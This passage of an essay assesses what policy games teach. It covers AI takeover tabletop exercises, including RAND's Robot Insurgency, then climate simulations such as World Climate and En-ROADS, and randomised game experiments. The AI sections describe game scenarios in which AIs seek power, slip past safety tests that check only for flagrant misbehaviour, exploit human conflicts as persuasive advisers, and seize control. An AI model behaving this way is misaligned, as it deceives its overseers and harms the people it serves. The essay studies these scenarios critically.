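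Adler's AI grew more capable each round, including at training its successors. Adler points out that a human player will probably make worse plans than a superintelligence would. An AI that loses in the game might therefore have won in reality. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed even when the player can't explain how they would work, but the result then reflects the facilitator's beliefs about superintelligence.

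Dice determined what Adler's AI valued. Like the organisers, Adler already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, and the dice represent the possibility of getting lucky or unlucky. The organisers choose the odds, however, and the odds largely fix how often humanity loses. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that four faces of a die give the AI hostile values. A hostile AI wins three games in four, and a friendly AI never seizes power. The share of games that end in a takeover will be

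4/6 × 3/4 = 1/2.

If the organisers change the table so that only one face gives hostile values, the share becomes

1/6 × 3/4 = 1/8.

In the second case, the players are no wiser and the AI is no weaker. Someone who heard that "half of all games end in takeover" would mainly learn what the organisers wrote on the table. The three-in-four figure would be more interesting because it depends on how people respond to a hostile AI, although it also depends on how generously the facilitator treats the AI's plans.

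Assumptions about governments can matter just as much. One player compared two of the project's exercises that they had taken part in. In the first, which was similar to a scenario called Plan A, the US administration was more competent and more worried about an AI catastrophe than the players expected it to be in real life. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called Optimal China, the Chinese government was competent and worried, but the other human players acted roughly as they expected their characters to act in real life, and the AIs won easily.

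The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail, it can carry on, probably win the race and accept some risk of a takeover. So when the United States proposes a pause, China is better off accepting almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes one, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and unafraid. The player thinks China would be in a difficult position even if it were ahead on safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power.

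Two sessions are too few to prove that this premise alone caused the different endings. The person playing the AI drew its values at random from a range that included good and bad ones, so they could differ between sessions. Others involved thought China could have bargained more boldly, and one of them wanted to try again. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. If it had begun five years earlier, China might have found something to offer.

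Players can leave these exercises with different conclusions mainly because the organisers of each session chose different governments to be competent and worried. For example, one newcomer might go home believing that a pause works, while another, having watched a capable government try and fail to arrange one, might conclude that nothing would have helped. Both could describe their session accurately and show on a questionnaire that the game had changed their minds.

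Someone who compares both sessions can learn that a pause may depend on which government wants it, which neither newcomer could learn from one session alone. The researcher Elizabeth Bartels's classification of policy games, summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, includes an "alternative conditions" game, which varies the setting in which people make decisions to see what changes. Together, the two exercises work like a small, informal version of this. Organisers would need to repeat each condition with several groups to find out how much the outcome depends on the premise and how much on the players.

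A reader of the player's account raised a further objection. The reader expected thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, because a system's aims depend on its users' instructions as well as its training. The exercise did include many AIs, but about five factions held some 90% of the computing power, money and access to important people. This concentration is also an assumption, and if it is wrong, it may be much harder for a single AI to win than the game suggests, although a world with many competing AIs could have its own dangers.

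### What a player's testimony is worth

Adler and the player of the two exercises had both learned about AI long before they played, and they chose to write about the experience. People who found a session dull seldom publish essays about it. These accounts therefore can't show how an average official would react, or how often players change their minds. A writer also can't easily tell how much the game contributed, since talking with a dozen informed people over lunch might have changed their mind just as much.

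Testimony is more useful when it includes a claim that other people can check. In Optimal China, the AI sought power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. The player concluded that good tests for power-seeking and persuasion were lacking. Anyone can check that conclusion against the tests that companies actually run. The game gave the player the idea, but whether the idea is right doesn't depend on what happened in the game.

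The same player drew another lesson from AIs that gained influence by advising everyone who mattered. Past a certain level of capability, every leader in the game needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. The player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises, but still suggested that developers should err on the side of preventing AIs from unduly influencing their users. This could be sensible caution, since a precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger. It could also be the effect Koehler described, in which people grow more confident in a premise because they have spent time acting on it. To tell which, we would need to know how likely the player considered such persuasion before the exercise.

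### RAND's simulated White House meetings

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, has designed exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), mainly to collect advice. Some define AGI as AI that can do every intellectual task a human can. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far, with players from government, industry, universities and other countries. Each takes two hours and requires no preparation.

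*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one crisis scenario, Robot Insurgency, over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the US President, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and did not communicate.

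Players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war, which might mean mobilising to pre-empt China in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players in every run wanted a faster way to trace attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

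Once they knew about the AI, players in all four runs wanted to attack it but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They asked for backups of essential systems, a way to shut down selected machines, and a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. In every run, at least some players also wanted plans to keep AI research going during an attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

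The four groups had 50 players in total: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 in the third. The scenario itself produced some of the agreement between these different groups, which makes that agreement weaker evidence than it might seem. Every group wanted to know who the attacker was, but RAND had withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn. Every group also discussed shutting down digital systems, which the government in the scenario was already considering.

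We may learn more about the players from the points on which the groups differed. Only two groups chose to discuss how the public would react. In those groups, some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Players in only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks everyone planned to use to coordinate. That warning is useful to the other three groups, and a survey of attitudes would not have produced it.

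Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts who had watched then picked out the issues that decisions depended on. The analysts included needs that players implied as well as those they stated, which leaves room for interpretation. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the four runs were not identical. They do not describe any survey of players' views. All four groups said that a back channel to Beijing would help, but perhaps most of the players had already thought so for years.

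The exercise clearly shows how beliefs about the cause of an attack can determine which policy people prefer. Players treated China as a suspect in the first turn, then as a necessary partner in the second, after they learned more about what had caused the same attack. Because they were saying what they would want *if* a rogue AI attacked, their advice can be sound even if such an attack is very unlikely. It isn't evidence that the 50 players had come to expect one.

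RAND's choice of premise also affected which remedies came up. Smith and colleagues think that US policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than through laws made in advance, so their exercise begins after prevention has failed. They asked players about information, capabilities and plans. None of the seven capabilities and five plans they list would slow AI development, whereas slowing it was how the humans won in the AI Futures exercise with a worried American government. In some versions of RAND's exercises, organisers also ask players what could have prevented the crisis. Asking every group this would reveal more about how players think catastrophe comes about.

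The team plans to rerun the crisis with some of the missing tools supplied, such as a quick way to trace the attack. If players with that tool still can't agree on a response, tracing attacks matters less than the first four groups thought. The rerun would test the players' advice, not their beliefs about AI, though few other exercises test either.

### Does playing a race make a race seem inevitable?

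In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, colleagues of Avin at Cambridge, warned against describing AI development as a race. They argued that a real race could tempt developers to neglect safety and could raise the risk of conflict between states. Talk of a race might help start one. Officials who hear that a rival country is racing have a reason to hurry and to distrust offers of cooperation, and the rival's officials will then see them racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

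The worry applies fairly strongly to a game like Intelligence Rising, because its players spend an afternoon competing in a race instead of only hearing about one. They represent two states and two companies, so unless the facilitator introduces one, there is no court, trade union or electorate that might slow everyone down. A player new to AI policy could easily mistake the game's starting positions for a description of the world.

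The game's designers, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, list the destabilising effects of AI races among its main lessons, along with the crucial role of international cooperation in reducing catastrophic risk. On this view, players need to experience a race to understand why they should avoid one. Leading companies and governments do compete, so a game in which they simply cooperated would also mislead players. Players reached many agreements in the 43 games, which shows that they can escape the race.

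This reply is sound but incomplete, because a player can learn that races are dangerous and also come to believe that nobody can stop them. Someone who holds both beliefs may well decide that the safest course is for their own country to win. The fragile agreements could encourage that conclusion, since a player who has watched a treaty collapse has reason to distrust the next one. We can't tell from the facilitators' reports whether players draw this conclusion. To find out, a survey would need to ask separately how dangerous a race would be, whether governments could avoid one, and what the player's own government should do.

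Other AI exercises suggest that players who start a game in competition can think differently by the end. RAND's players first suspected China but ended up wanting to work with it, because the scenario gave them a common enemy. But real governments may never get such clear proof that an AI is acting alone.

### Other games, and one that graded answers

Many organisations now run AI exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation on AI and national security, held at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington in April 2025, and includes one attendee's testimony. Researchers at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran an AI "megagame", in which many teams pursue opposing goals at once, and interviewed players afterwards. Players often mentioned chaos, though not always as a complaint. One suggested that it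 is easy to neglect your morals when you have material goals. The researchers found that playing a role helped people understand opposing viewpoints.

The interviewee describes learning something about their own conduct by playing, which a lecture can't offer. A person who cut corners for points has some reason to doubt that executives would resist much larger rewards. But cutting corners in a game harms nobody, so people may behave worse in play than they would with lives at stake.

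The browser game Universal Paperclips, which Frank Lantz released in 2017, puts the player in a position like Adler's. The player is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and ends up turning the whole universe into them. There are no other human players, no facilitator and no debrief. The game is very good at conveying the idea that a system could destroy everything people value without hating anyone. It offers no evidence that real AI systems will have such goals, because Lantz's rules leave the player little else to do.

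A game about a more modest subject shows how designers could measure what players learn. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a party game about the biases and habits of generative AI, which produces text and images. Ten groups of three, mostly friends, played it. Each player answered seven open-ended questions before and after the game, such as how generative AI represents social and cultural elements in images. The researchers graded each answer as accurate (1), showing no clear understanding (0) or flawed (−1).

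Players receive one of three grades before the game and again afterward, which gives nine possible combinations. A player who moves from 0 to 1 has learned something, and one who moves from −1 to 1 has corrected a mistake. The scheme can also detect harm, because a move from 1 to −1 means the game confused a player who had understood the matter. An average score would hide this decline if other players improved. The study had no comparison group, and 30 players are too few for precise estimates, but the researchers looked for false beliefs as well as new knowledge.

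The organisers of an AI catastrophe game could grade players' beliefs this way about, for example, a particular company's safety tests, but not their answers about the probability of extinction. If they asked at the start and end of a session, they would learn whether anyone had left with a mistaken belief.

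## Surveys before and after climate policy simulations

Researchers who study climate games have asked hundreds of players the same questions before and after a session, which organisers of AI games rarely do. The best-documented game is World Climate, which more than 42,000 people in 77 countries played between August 2015 and May 2018. For their 2018 study, Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed 39 sessions in eight countries. The 2,042 players were aged from 11 to over 75 and included schoolchildren in Miami, business students in Germany and executives studying at MIT.

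### A session of World Climate

A session takes one and a half to three hours. The facilitator plays a senior UN official and divides the players into six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each player reads a two-page memo about their delegation's emissions, negotiating goals and public opinion at home. The facilitator then gives a short talk about what will happen if emissions continue as usual, and asks for an agreement that keeps warming in 2100 well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels.

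Each delegation decides when its fossil-fuel emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and by what percentage a year. It also decides how hard to work to protect or plant forests, and how much money to give to a UN climate fund or request from it. The delegations bargain face to face, and then one member of each announces its pledge in a short speech. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, which calculates the resulting warming in about a second.

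In the researchers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short. The pledges often resemble those made under the Paris Agreement and lead to about 3.3°C of warming. In many sessions, global emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly. Players expect the carbon dioxide in the air to fall too, and are surprised when C-ROADS shows it still rising. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, where the water keeps rising as long as the tap runs faster than the drain. Emissions are about twice what oceans and land remove, so a slight fall in emissions doesn't stop carbon dioxide from building up.

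The facilitator also describes what that much warming would do, for example with maps of flooded coastal cities. The delegations then negotiate once or twice more, and each time the facilitator runs the new pledges through the model. The session ends with a debrief in which players discuss what happened and try other policies in C-ROADS.

The surveys measure the combined effect of the talk, the maps, the arguments with other players and the unexpected result from the model, any of which could change a player's answers. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest comparing the game with a traditional lecture. Without that comparison, it's possible that players learned as much from the slides as from playing.

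### What the players' answers showed

The researchers combined related questions into scales from 0 to 1. The urgency scale covers worry, guilt, fear, alarm, anger and how much the issue matters to the player personally. On the hope scale, players place themselves between hopeless and hopeful and between discouraged and empowered. Intent is how likely players say they are to cut their carbon footprint, discuss climate change with family, friends and peers, or take political action. About 860 players gave usable answers both before and after the simulation.

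| Measure | Before | After | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intent to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Knowledge of impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Knows that humans are the main cause | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |

These effects are between small and medium, and much smaller than players' own accounts suggest. When the researchers asked directly whether the session had changed their motivation to address climate change, about 40% of players said it had increased a lot and another 41% a little, yet the average intent score rose by only 0.04. Part of the difference arises because many players already scored near the top of the scale. But people also tend to give a session credit when asked what it did for them. Organisers of AI games who ask only "Did this change how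 you think?" should therefore expect answers that overstate the effect.

The questions about impacts are a weak test of knowledge. They list six harms, such as fiercer storms and rising seas, all of which climate scientists expect. A player who had simply become more alarmed, and so rated every harm as more likely, would have scored as better informed.

The question about accumulation is a better test because a player who wants to please the organiser still has to work out the right answer. The share of players who answered it correctly rose from 33% to 50%, which is the best evidence in the study that their reasoning improved. Half of them still got it wrong after a session designed to teach this point.

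Players became more hopeful on average, but their answers also varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 0.18 before the session to 0.21 after it. Some players probably left less hopeful than they arrived, which matters to anyone worried about fatalism.

### Feelings, knowledge and the intention to act

Rooney-Varga and colleagues tested whether players who learned more also gained more intent to act, as people who try to inform the public about a danger often assume. They used regression, which estimates how closely two changes go together among people who are alike in other measured ways. Gains in knowledge of causes, impacts or accumulation had no statistically significant association with gains in intent. A gain in urgency that was one standard deviation larger went with a gain in intent that was 0.34 standard deviations larger. The figure for hope was 0.19. The results for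 players' desire to learn more were similar.

If this is right, a player's stronger intention to act is not evidence that they understand the problem better. If a faulty version of C-ROADS doubled the warming from every tonne of carbon dioxide, its players would probably feel more urgency than players of the real one, and intend to do more. An AI game has no tested model, so its organisers have even less reason to treat players' intention to act as a sign that they have learned something true.

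But the result does not show that knowledge is useless for motivating people. Players who learned more about impacts also gained more urgency, with an association of 0.28, and urgency went with intent. Multiplying the two gives the rough size of an indirect path from knowledge to intent:

0.28 × 0.34 ≈ 0.10

The regression compares players whose urgency rose by the same amount, so it cannot detect any effect that knowledge has by making players feel more urgency. It might also have missed a weak direct effect, because the researchers scored each player's answers about causes and accumulation only as right or wrong.

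The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. Gains in urgency predicted gains in knowledge of impacts about as well as the reverse, and players who were more worried beforehand learned more. Perhaps worried people pay closer attention, or perhaps the six questions about harms partly measure worry. Players who finished the session enthusiastic might also have rated both their urgency and their intent higher, which would link the two even if neither caused the other.

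### Players who oppose regulation

In the United States, people who believe strongly in free markets are more likely to reject climate science. About 160 of the American players who gave usable answers opposed government regulation of the market, and nearly 300 favoured it. Before the game, 65% of the opponents knew that humans are the main cause of climate change, compared with 86% of the supporters. Afterwards, the figures were 82% and 91%. The opponents' urgency rose from 0.70 to 0.77 and the supporters' from 0.76 to 0.80. The opponents' gain in urgency gives an effect size of

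0.07 ÷ 0.14 = 0.50,

although the text of the paper gives 0.62.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that the two groups no longer differed significantly in knowledge, urgency or intent after the game, but this depends on how strict a test they used. Running many tests produces some apparently significant results by luck, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by their 104 tests and accepted only results with a p-value below 0.00048. This is a sensible precaution against claiming an effect that isn't there, but it also makes it easy to conclude that a gap has closed when it hasn't. By the usual threshold, supporters of regulation still scored higher on urgency and on all three kinds of knowledge. The game narrowed the gap between the groups, but there was no clear sign of a remaining difference only in intent.

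The opponents were also the more hopeful group, both before the game (0.62 against 0.55) and after it (0.65 against 0.59). People who think a problem is less urgent may find it easier to be hopeful about it, so a high hope score does not always indicate efficacy.

### Did the least concerned players gain most?

The researchers divided players into thirds by their score on the first survey. As with urgency, scores on the other measures rose in the lowest third and slipped in the highest.

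| Measure | Lowest third, before and after | Effect size | Highest third, before and after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to act | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.95 | −0.33 |
| Urgency | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.87 | −0.15 |
| Hope | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.76 | −0.15 |
| Knowledge of impacts | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.98 | −0.57 |

Rooney-Varga and colleagues propose a ceiling effect, which explains why the highest third gained little but not why their average fell on all four measures. Regression to the mean also predicts the fall. Everyone in the highest third for knowledge of impacts had a perfect score on the first survey, so their scores could only stay the same or fall on the second. Some of them had probably chosen the top answer to a question they would usually have been less sure about.

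For intent, a real gain of 0.04 for everyone, plus chance errors that added 0.07 in the lowest third and subtracted 0.06 in the highest, would produce the figures in the table. The effect size of −0.33 in the highest third looks worse than it is. It is a fall of only 0.02 divided by a very small spread, because players in that third gave almost identical answers.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving players the survey twice before the game, perhaps a week apart. They would sort players into thirds by their first set of answers and measure gains from the second. A player placed in the lowest third because of a bad day would then have a chance to recover before the measurement began.

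The 2018 data also allow a rougher check that identifies less engaged players without using their scores. Players whose courses required them to attend gained about as much as volunteers, and a regression found no association between views on regulation and gains. So World Climate seems to affect reluctant or sceptical players about as much as others. That would still be useful to an organiser, even if the game has no extra effect on these players.

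*Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action Through the World Climate Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, 2021) covers 41 American sessions with 2,080 players. The researchers sorted players by their social values into "individualist-hierarchs", who favour personal freedom, competition and clear social ranks, and "communitarian-egalitarians", who favour interdependence and equality. The individualists started with less knowledge, urgency and intent, and gained more on every measure. Their values also shifted towards the communitarians', with an effect size of 0.3, while the communitarians' values did not shift significantly.

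Regression to the mean would produce some shift of this kind even if the game had no effect. Rooney-Varga, Rath and colleagues presented slides about the study showing that 109 of the 529 players who began as individualists ended as communitarians, while 88 of the 572 who began as communitarians went the other way. The net movement was 21 people out of 1,101, or about 2%.

The game may still have shifted players' values. If chance errors alone explained the results, the communitarians should have moved towards the individualists by a similar amount, but on average they hardly moved. Perhaps errors pulled each group towards the middle by 0.15 while the game moved everyone towards communitarian values by 0.15. That would explain both results, but the game's effect would be only half of the individualists' measured shift. In any case, nobody can score a preference for equality over competition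 as correct.

### Learning which policies work

The surveys of World Climate cover players' feelings, knowledge and intentions, but barely cover which policies they favour. A newer game, the Climate Action Simulation, deals more directly with policy choices. It uses En-ROADS, a model of the world's energy system and climate. Players can tax coal, subsidise solar power, insulate buildings or plant forests, and see how each policy affects the temperature in 2100.

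*The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a session in which delegations represent interests instead of countries. They include fossil-fuel and nuclear companies, renewable energy companies, farmers and landowners, officials who set a carbon price, and activists called Climate Hawks. The facilitator gives the fossil-fuel delegation sweets to symbolize its wealth, and gives the activists paper and pens to make protest signs. The version of the model used in the paper predicted 4.2°C of warming without new policies.

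As in World Climate, the first round of pledges usually fails. If the second does too and time is short, the facilitator takes new offers from players until the pledges meet the target in the model. During the debrief, the facilitator can change one policy at a time, so that players see how much each contributes and that none is enough alone. Players first watch their own plan fail and then see one that works, which may help explain why many report both more urgency and more confidence in their ability to help. In an AI game that ends with a takeover, players may never see a plan succeed.

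The first evaluation covered five sessions with 344 people, of whom 173 completed both surveys. Afterward, they worried more about climate change (effect size 0.28) and felt more empowered (0.36). They were also slightly less inclined to believe that new technologies would solve the problem, and slightly more inclined to believe that existing ones could cut emissions dramatically.

Only one session, of MBA students at MIT in 2014, included questions about support for particular policies, and 30 of its 60 players completed both surveys. Support for ending fossil-fuel subsidies rose from 3.21 to 3.61 on a scale that went up to 4. Support for a carbon price whose revenue is returned rose from 3.38 to 3.63, but only 16 people answered that question both times, so a one-point rise from four of them would account for the whole increase. Nearly everyone already gave the highest rating to more efficient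 vehicles, so support for that policy had little room to rise.

Another result from the same session shows how hard it can be to judge whether a survey answer is correct. The share of students who agreed that atmospheric carbon dioxide would stabilise if people burned dramatically less fossil fuel fell from 73% before the game to 50% after it. The researchers counted this as improved understanding of how far emissions must fall. However, if emissions are about twice what oceans and land remove, halving them would stop the rise, at least for a while. The students may have learned that the problem is harder than they thought, or just become more pessimistic.

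In a much larger study, *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*, Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026) held 37 sessions with 949 participants. Some played the full game, and others explored the simulator in a workshop. According to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026), the participants included members of Congress, mayors, diplomats and senior executives.

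After the session, participants were better at identifying policies that have a large effect in the model, such as carbon pricing, cutting methane and making buildings more efficient. They were also better at recognising popular measures that have little effect on near-term emissions, including tree planting, storing carbon in soil and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026) also includes research into new energy sources such as nuclear fusion among the low-impact measures.

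This is a change in participants' causal models, which is more useful than a rise in alarm. Someone who worries more about warming but puts all their effort into planting trees will achieve little. The change is an improvement to the extent that En-ROADS ranks the policies correctly. Its builders test it against historical data and other models. But people can believe a policy would work without supporting it. A senator could learn from En-ROADS that a carbon price is very effective and still vote against one because it would raise petrol prices.

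Only about 290 of the 949 participants, just under a third, completed both surveys, compared with 42% in World Climate. Members of Congress attended the sessions, but they may not have answered the surveys, so we can conclude little about what they learned.

Like the two World Climate surveys, the study of decision-makers compared participants' answers only with their own earlier answers. This is a smaller problem for the policy rankings than for urgency, because being asked twice about methane cuts and tree planting is unlikely to teach someone their relative effects. But an hour's lecture with a good chart might have taught participants the same ranking. Muradova and Beauvais's experiment with a placebo game is a better guide to what play itself adds to people's feelings and attitudes.

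### What players did afterwards

Intentions recorded right after an exciting game may not last. *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 1,246 participants in the Climate Action Simulation, with gains in knowledge and engagement that lasted six months. The gains did not depend on players' social or political values, which is some evidence against the 2021 finding that individualists gain more, although that study used a different game.

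The 2025 study also reports that playing led to real-world actions, which participants themselves attributed to the simulation, according to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025). Someone who played the game in March and bought a heat pump in July may credit the game when a researcher asks in September, even if they bought the pump because their old boiler had broken. People who had acted on climate change would also have had more reason to answer a follow-up survey than people who hadn't.

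In the study of decision-makers, researchers interviewed 42 participants, and most said they had taken or planned climate-related actions. Some described changes within organisations, such as charging departments for their emissions or moving investments. Others planned to cut their own emissions or lobby for new policies. MIT Sloan's list also includes sharing En-ROADS with other people, which cuts no emissions by itself. Counting plans together with completed actions makes the result look stronger. Researchers could easily verify internal carbon prices from company records and check a year later how many of the planned ones existed.

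The interviews are more useful for explaining how people think they changed. A quarter of the decision-makers interviewed said that talking with other participants had influenced what they learned and planned to do. Many said they felt part of a group capable of making a difference. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* describes an interview study in which students who had played World Climate said the game had raised their perception of the risk and also reported more collective efficacy. These accounts suggest that a frightening game need not leave players feeling helpless.

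Many of the researchers had a stake in the results. Climate Interactive's *Peer-Reviewed Research & Publications* lists the 2018, 2020, 2021, 2025 and 2026 studies as work by its own staff, and the organisation developed En-ROADS with MIT Sloan, where several other co-authors work. Members of the research team also ran 29 of the 39 sessions in the 2018 study. They had good reason to run those sessions well, and players had reason to be polite to them. The team did publish the full 2018 data so that others could check their analysis. Gains were mostly similar when less experienced facilitators ran the game, although hope rose more in the team's own sessions.

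Public records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what players remember or choose to tell a researcher. *The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS on Policymakers' Public Communications* compares nearly 1.7 million Twitter posts from 140 policymakers who had used En-ROADS and 447 who had not. Those who had used the simulator posted more about the urgency and scale of climate change, and more about policies that are effective in the model.

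Policymakers who chose to take part tended to post more about climate change than those who did not. The analysis therefore adjusted for each policymaker's usual level of posting on the subject and for months when everyone discussed it more. The increase in posts about urgency and scale remained after this adjustment. The study reports no such result for posts about effective policies, so its evidence is stronger for a change in alarm than for a change in judgment about policy.

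The adjustment can't rule out that a policymaker's interest in climate change was already growing. A senator who had just joined an energy committee might accept an invitation to try En-ROADS and start posting about climate change in the same month. A researcher could address this problem by inviting a large group of legislators and drawing lots to decide who attends this year and who attends next year.

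Page, Noiseux and Hemmila report in *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?* that more than 120 members of Congress have taken part in En-ROADS workshops. They set out to compare participants' speeches, interviews, social media posts and legislative work in the year before a workshop with those in the year after. Legislative work is a more demanding measure than posts because a member who sponsors a carbon-pricing bill takes a political risk. But party leaders decide which bills have a chance, and an election can change the agenda within a year, so the researchers would also need to look at members who did not attend.

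## Randomised experiments with games

Randomised experiments can show what playing a game adds, which the World Climate surveys couldn't do because they had no comparison group. Most of these experiments test short computer games that people play alone, and the games' effects on players' opinions are usually small and sometimes too small to detect.

### A climate story with no good ending

Muradova and Beauvais tested their story game on 1,738 adults in the United Kingdom in early 2021 and 1,290 in the United States in the summer of 2022. Players played their future selves in 2121 (2122 in the American version) and chose a region to start in. The researchers used government risk assessments to match regions to disasters, so players who chose London began with food shortages, those who chose Scotland with floods, and those who chose California with wildfires. Every path ended badly, and after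 each ending players started again in another region until they had played through all five disasters.

In the UK, 72% of people who played the climate game said they had imagined how their future self would feel and think, compared with 49% of those who played the placebo game about winged beasts. The researchers combined answers about how sympathetic, empathic, moved and concerned players felt into a scale from 0 to 1. Climate players scored 0.26 higher than placebo players in the UK (1.06 standard deviations) and 0.21 higher in the US (0.72 standard deviations). They also felt more helpless, sad, guilty, anxious and angry, and less happy.

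Their opinions hardly differed from those of the placebo players. The table gives the difference between the two groups after play, with its standard error in brackets. As a rule of thumb, a difference smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| The climate is changing (1–5) | −0.02 (0.04) | −0.13 (0.07) |
| Humans are the cause (1–4) | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.08 (0.05) |
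| It will harm me (1–5) | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| It will harm future generations (1–5) | −0.02 (0.05) | −0.13 (0.07) |
| Tax fossil fuels more (1–5) | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.03 (0.09) |
| Subsidise renewable energy (1–5) | 0.03 (0.05) | −0.06 (0.09) |
| Ban the least efficient appliances (1–5) | 0.06 (0.06) | −0.07 (0.08) |
| Would sign a climate petition | 1 point (2) | 2 points (3) |

The British study was large enough to rule out all but a small effect on these questions. About 48% of placebo players were willing to sign the petition, and the climate game probably changed that share by somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. For fossil-fuel taxes, the largest plausible gain is about 0.15 points on the five-point scale, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. The American estimates are less precise, and three of the four estimates for beliefs are in the direction of less concern.

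Participants also said, at the start and end of the survey, how often they intended to discuss climate change with others, and the results are confusing. In the UK, this intention rose in both groups, including the one that had played a game about fighting winged beasts for 15 minutes. It rose slightly more after the climate game, by 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.04. The results section reports a clearer gain of 0.20 in the US, but the paper's conclusion mentions a gain only in the UK. The two groups' answers after play did not differ significantly in either country.

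Muradova and Beauvais attribute the placebo players' gain to the half-page about extreme weather that everyone read first. But when they left it out for some of the American placebo players, they found no difference. Perhaps answering questions about climate change is enough to make people say they will discuss it. With only a before-and-after survey, that gain would look like an effect of the game.

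### Did empathy and despair cancel out?

Muradova and Beauvais suspect that the game had two opposite effects, which cancelled out. They looked for these effects using mediation analysis, which divides a game's total effect into an indirect part that works through another variable, here empathy, and a direct part that includes everything else.

The calculation has three steps. The researchers first measure how much the game raises empathy, which in the UK was 0.26. Next, among people who played the same game, they estimate how strongly empathy goes with belief in climate change. They report an indirect effect of 0.52 on an index that adds up three belief questions, which implies that someone at the top of the empathy scale scored about 2 points higher than someone at the bottom:

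0.26 × 2 = 0.52.

Finally, they count the rest of the total effect as the direct effect, which was −0.57. The two parts add up to −0.05, or almost nothing. In the US, the indirect effect was 0.99 and the direct effect was −1.28. Taken at face value, these results mean that the game moved people emotionally, which strengthened their beliefs, but also weakened their beliefs in some other way, perhaps by making them feel hopeless.

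The link between empathy and belief is much weaker evidence than the comparison in the table, because the experiment randomised who played the climate game but not who felt empathy. People who were already worried about the climate were probably more moved by the story, so empathy would correlate with belief even if it had no effect on belief.

Suppose that this is the whole explanation and that the game changed nobody's beliefs. It still raises empathy by 0.26, and each full step of empathy still goes with 2 points of belief. The analysis would report an indirect effect of 0.52. Because the total is zero, it would also report a direct effect of

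0 − 0.52 = −0.52.

That is very close to the observed −0.57. The two opposite effects may be real, but a game with no effect on beliefs could have produced nearly the same numbers.

The analysis of the petition gives another reason for caution. The direct effect was positive (0.14) but the indirect effect through empathy was negative (−0.13), so players who felt more empathy were less willing to sign, even though they believed more strongly in climate change. It is hard to think of a simple reason why empathy would have both effects, though people may be that inconsistent.

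A better test would randomise the emotion as well. For example, half the players could meet a family who lose their home in the flood, while the other half read about the same flood without the family. Muradova and Beauvais recommend a different variation, in which the player is a hero who can change the course of events. They acknowledge that they did not test whether hopelessness explains their results.

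### The average effect of games on attitudes

The climate story did worse than most games researchers have tested. *Video Games and Attitude Change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) combined many studies of narrative video games. It measured effects with g, which is nearly the same as d. The average effect on explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, was 0.24, based on 101 estimates, so the average player's attitude was further in the game's direction than those of about 59% of the people it was compared with. The average effect on implicit attitudes was 0.36, based on 18 estimates. Psychologists infer these indirectly, for example from how quickly someone pairs a group's name with pleasant or unpleasant words.

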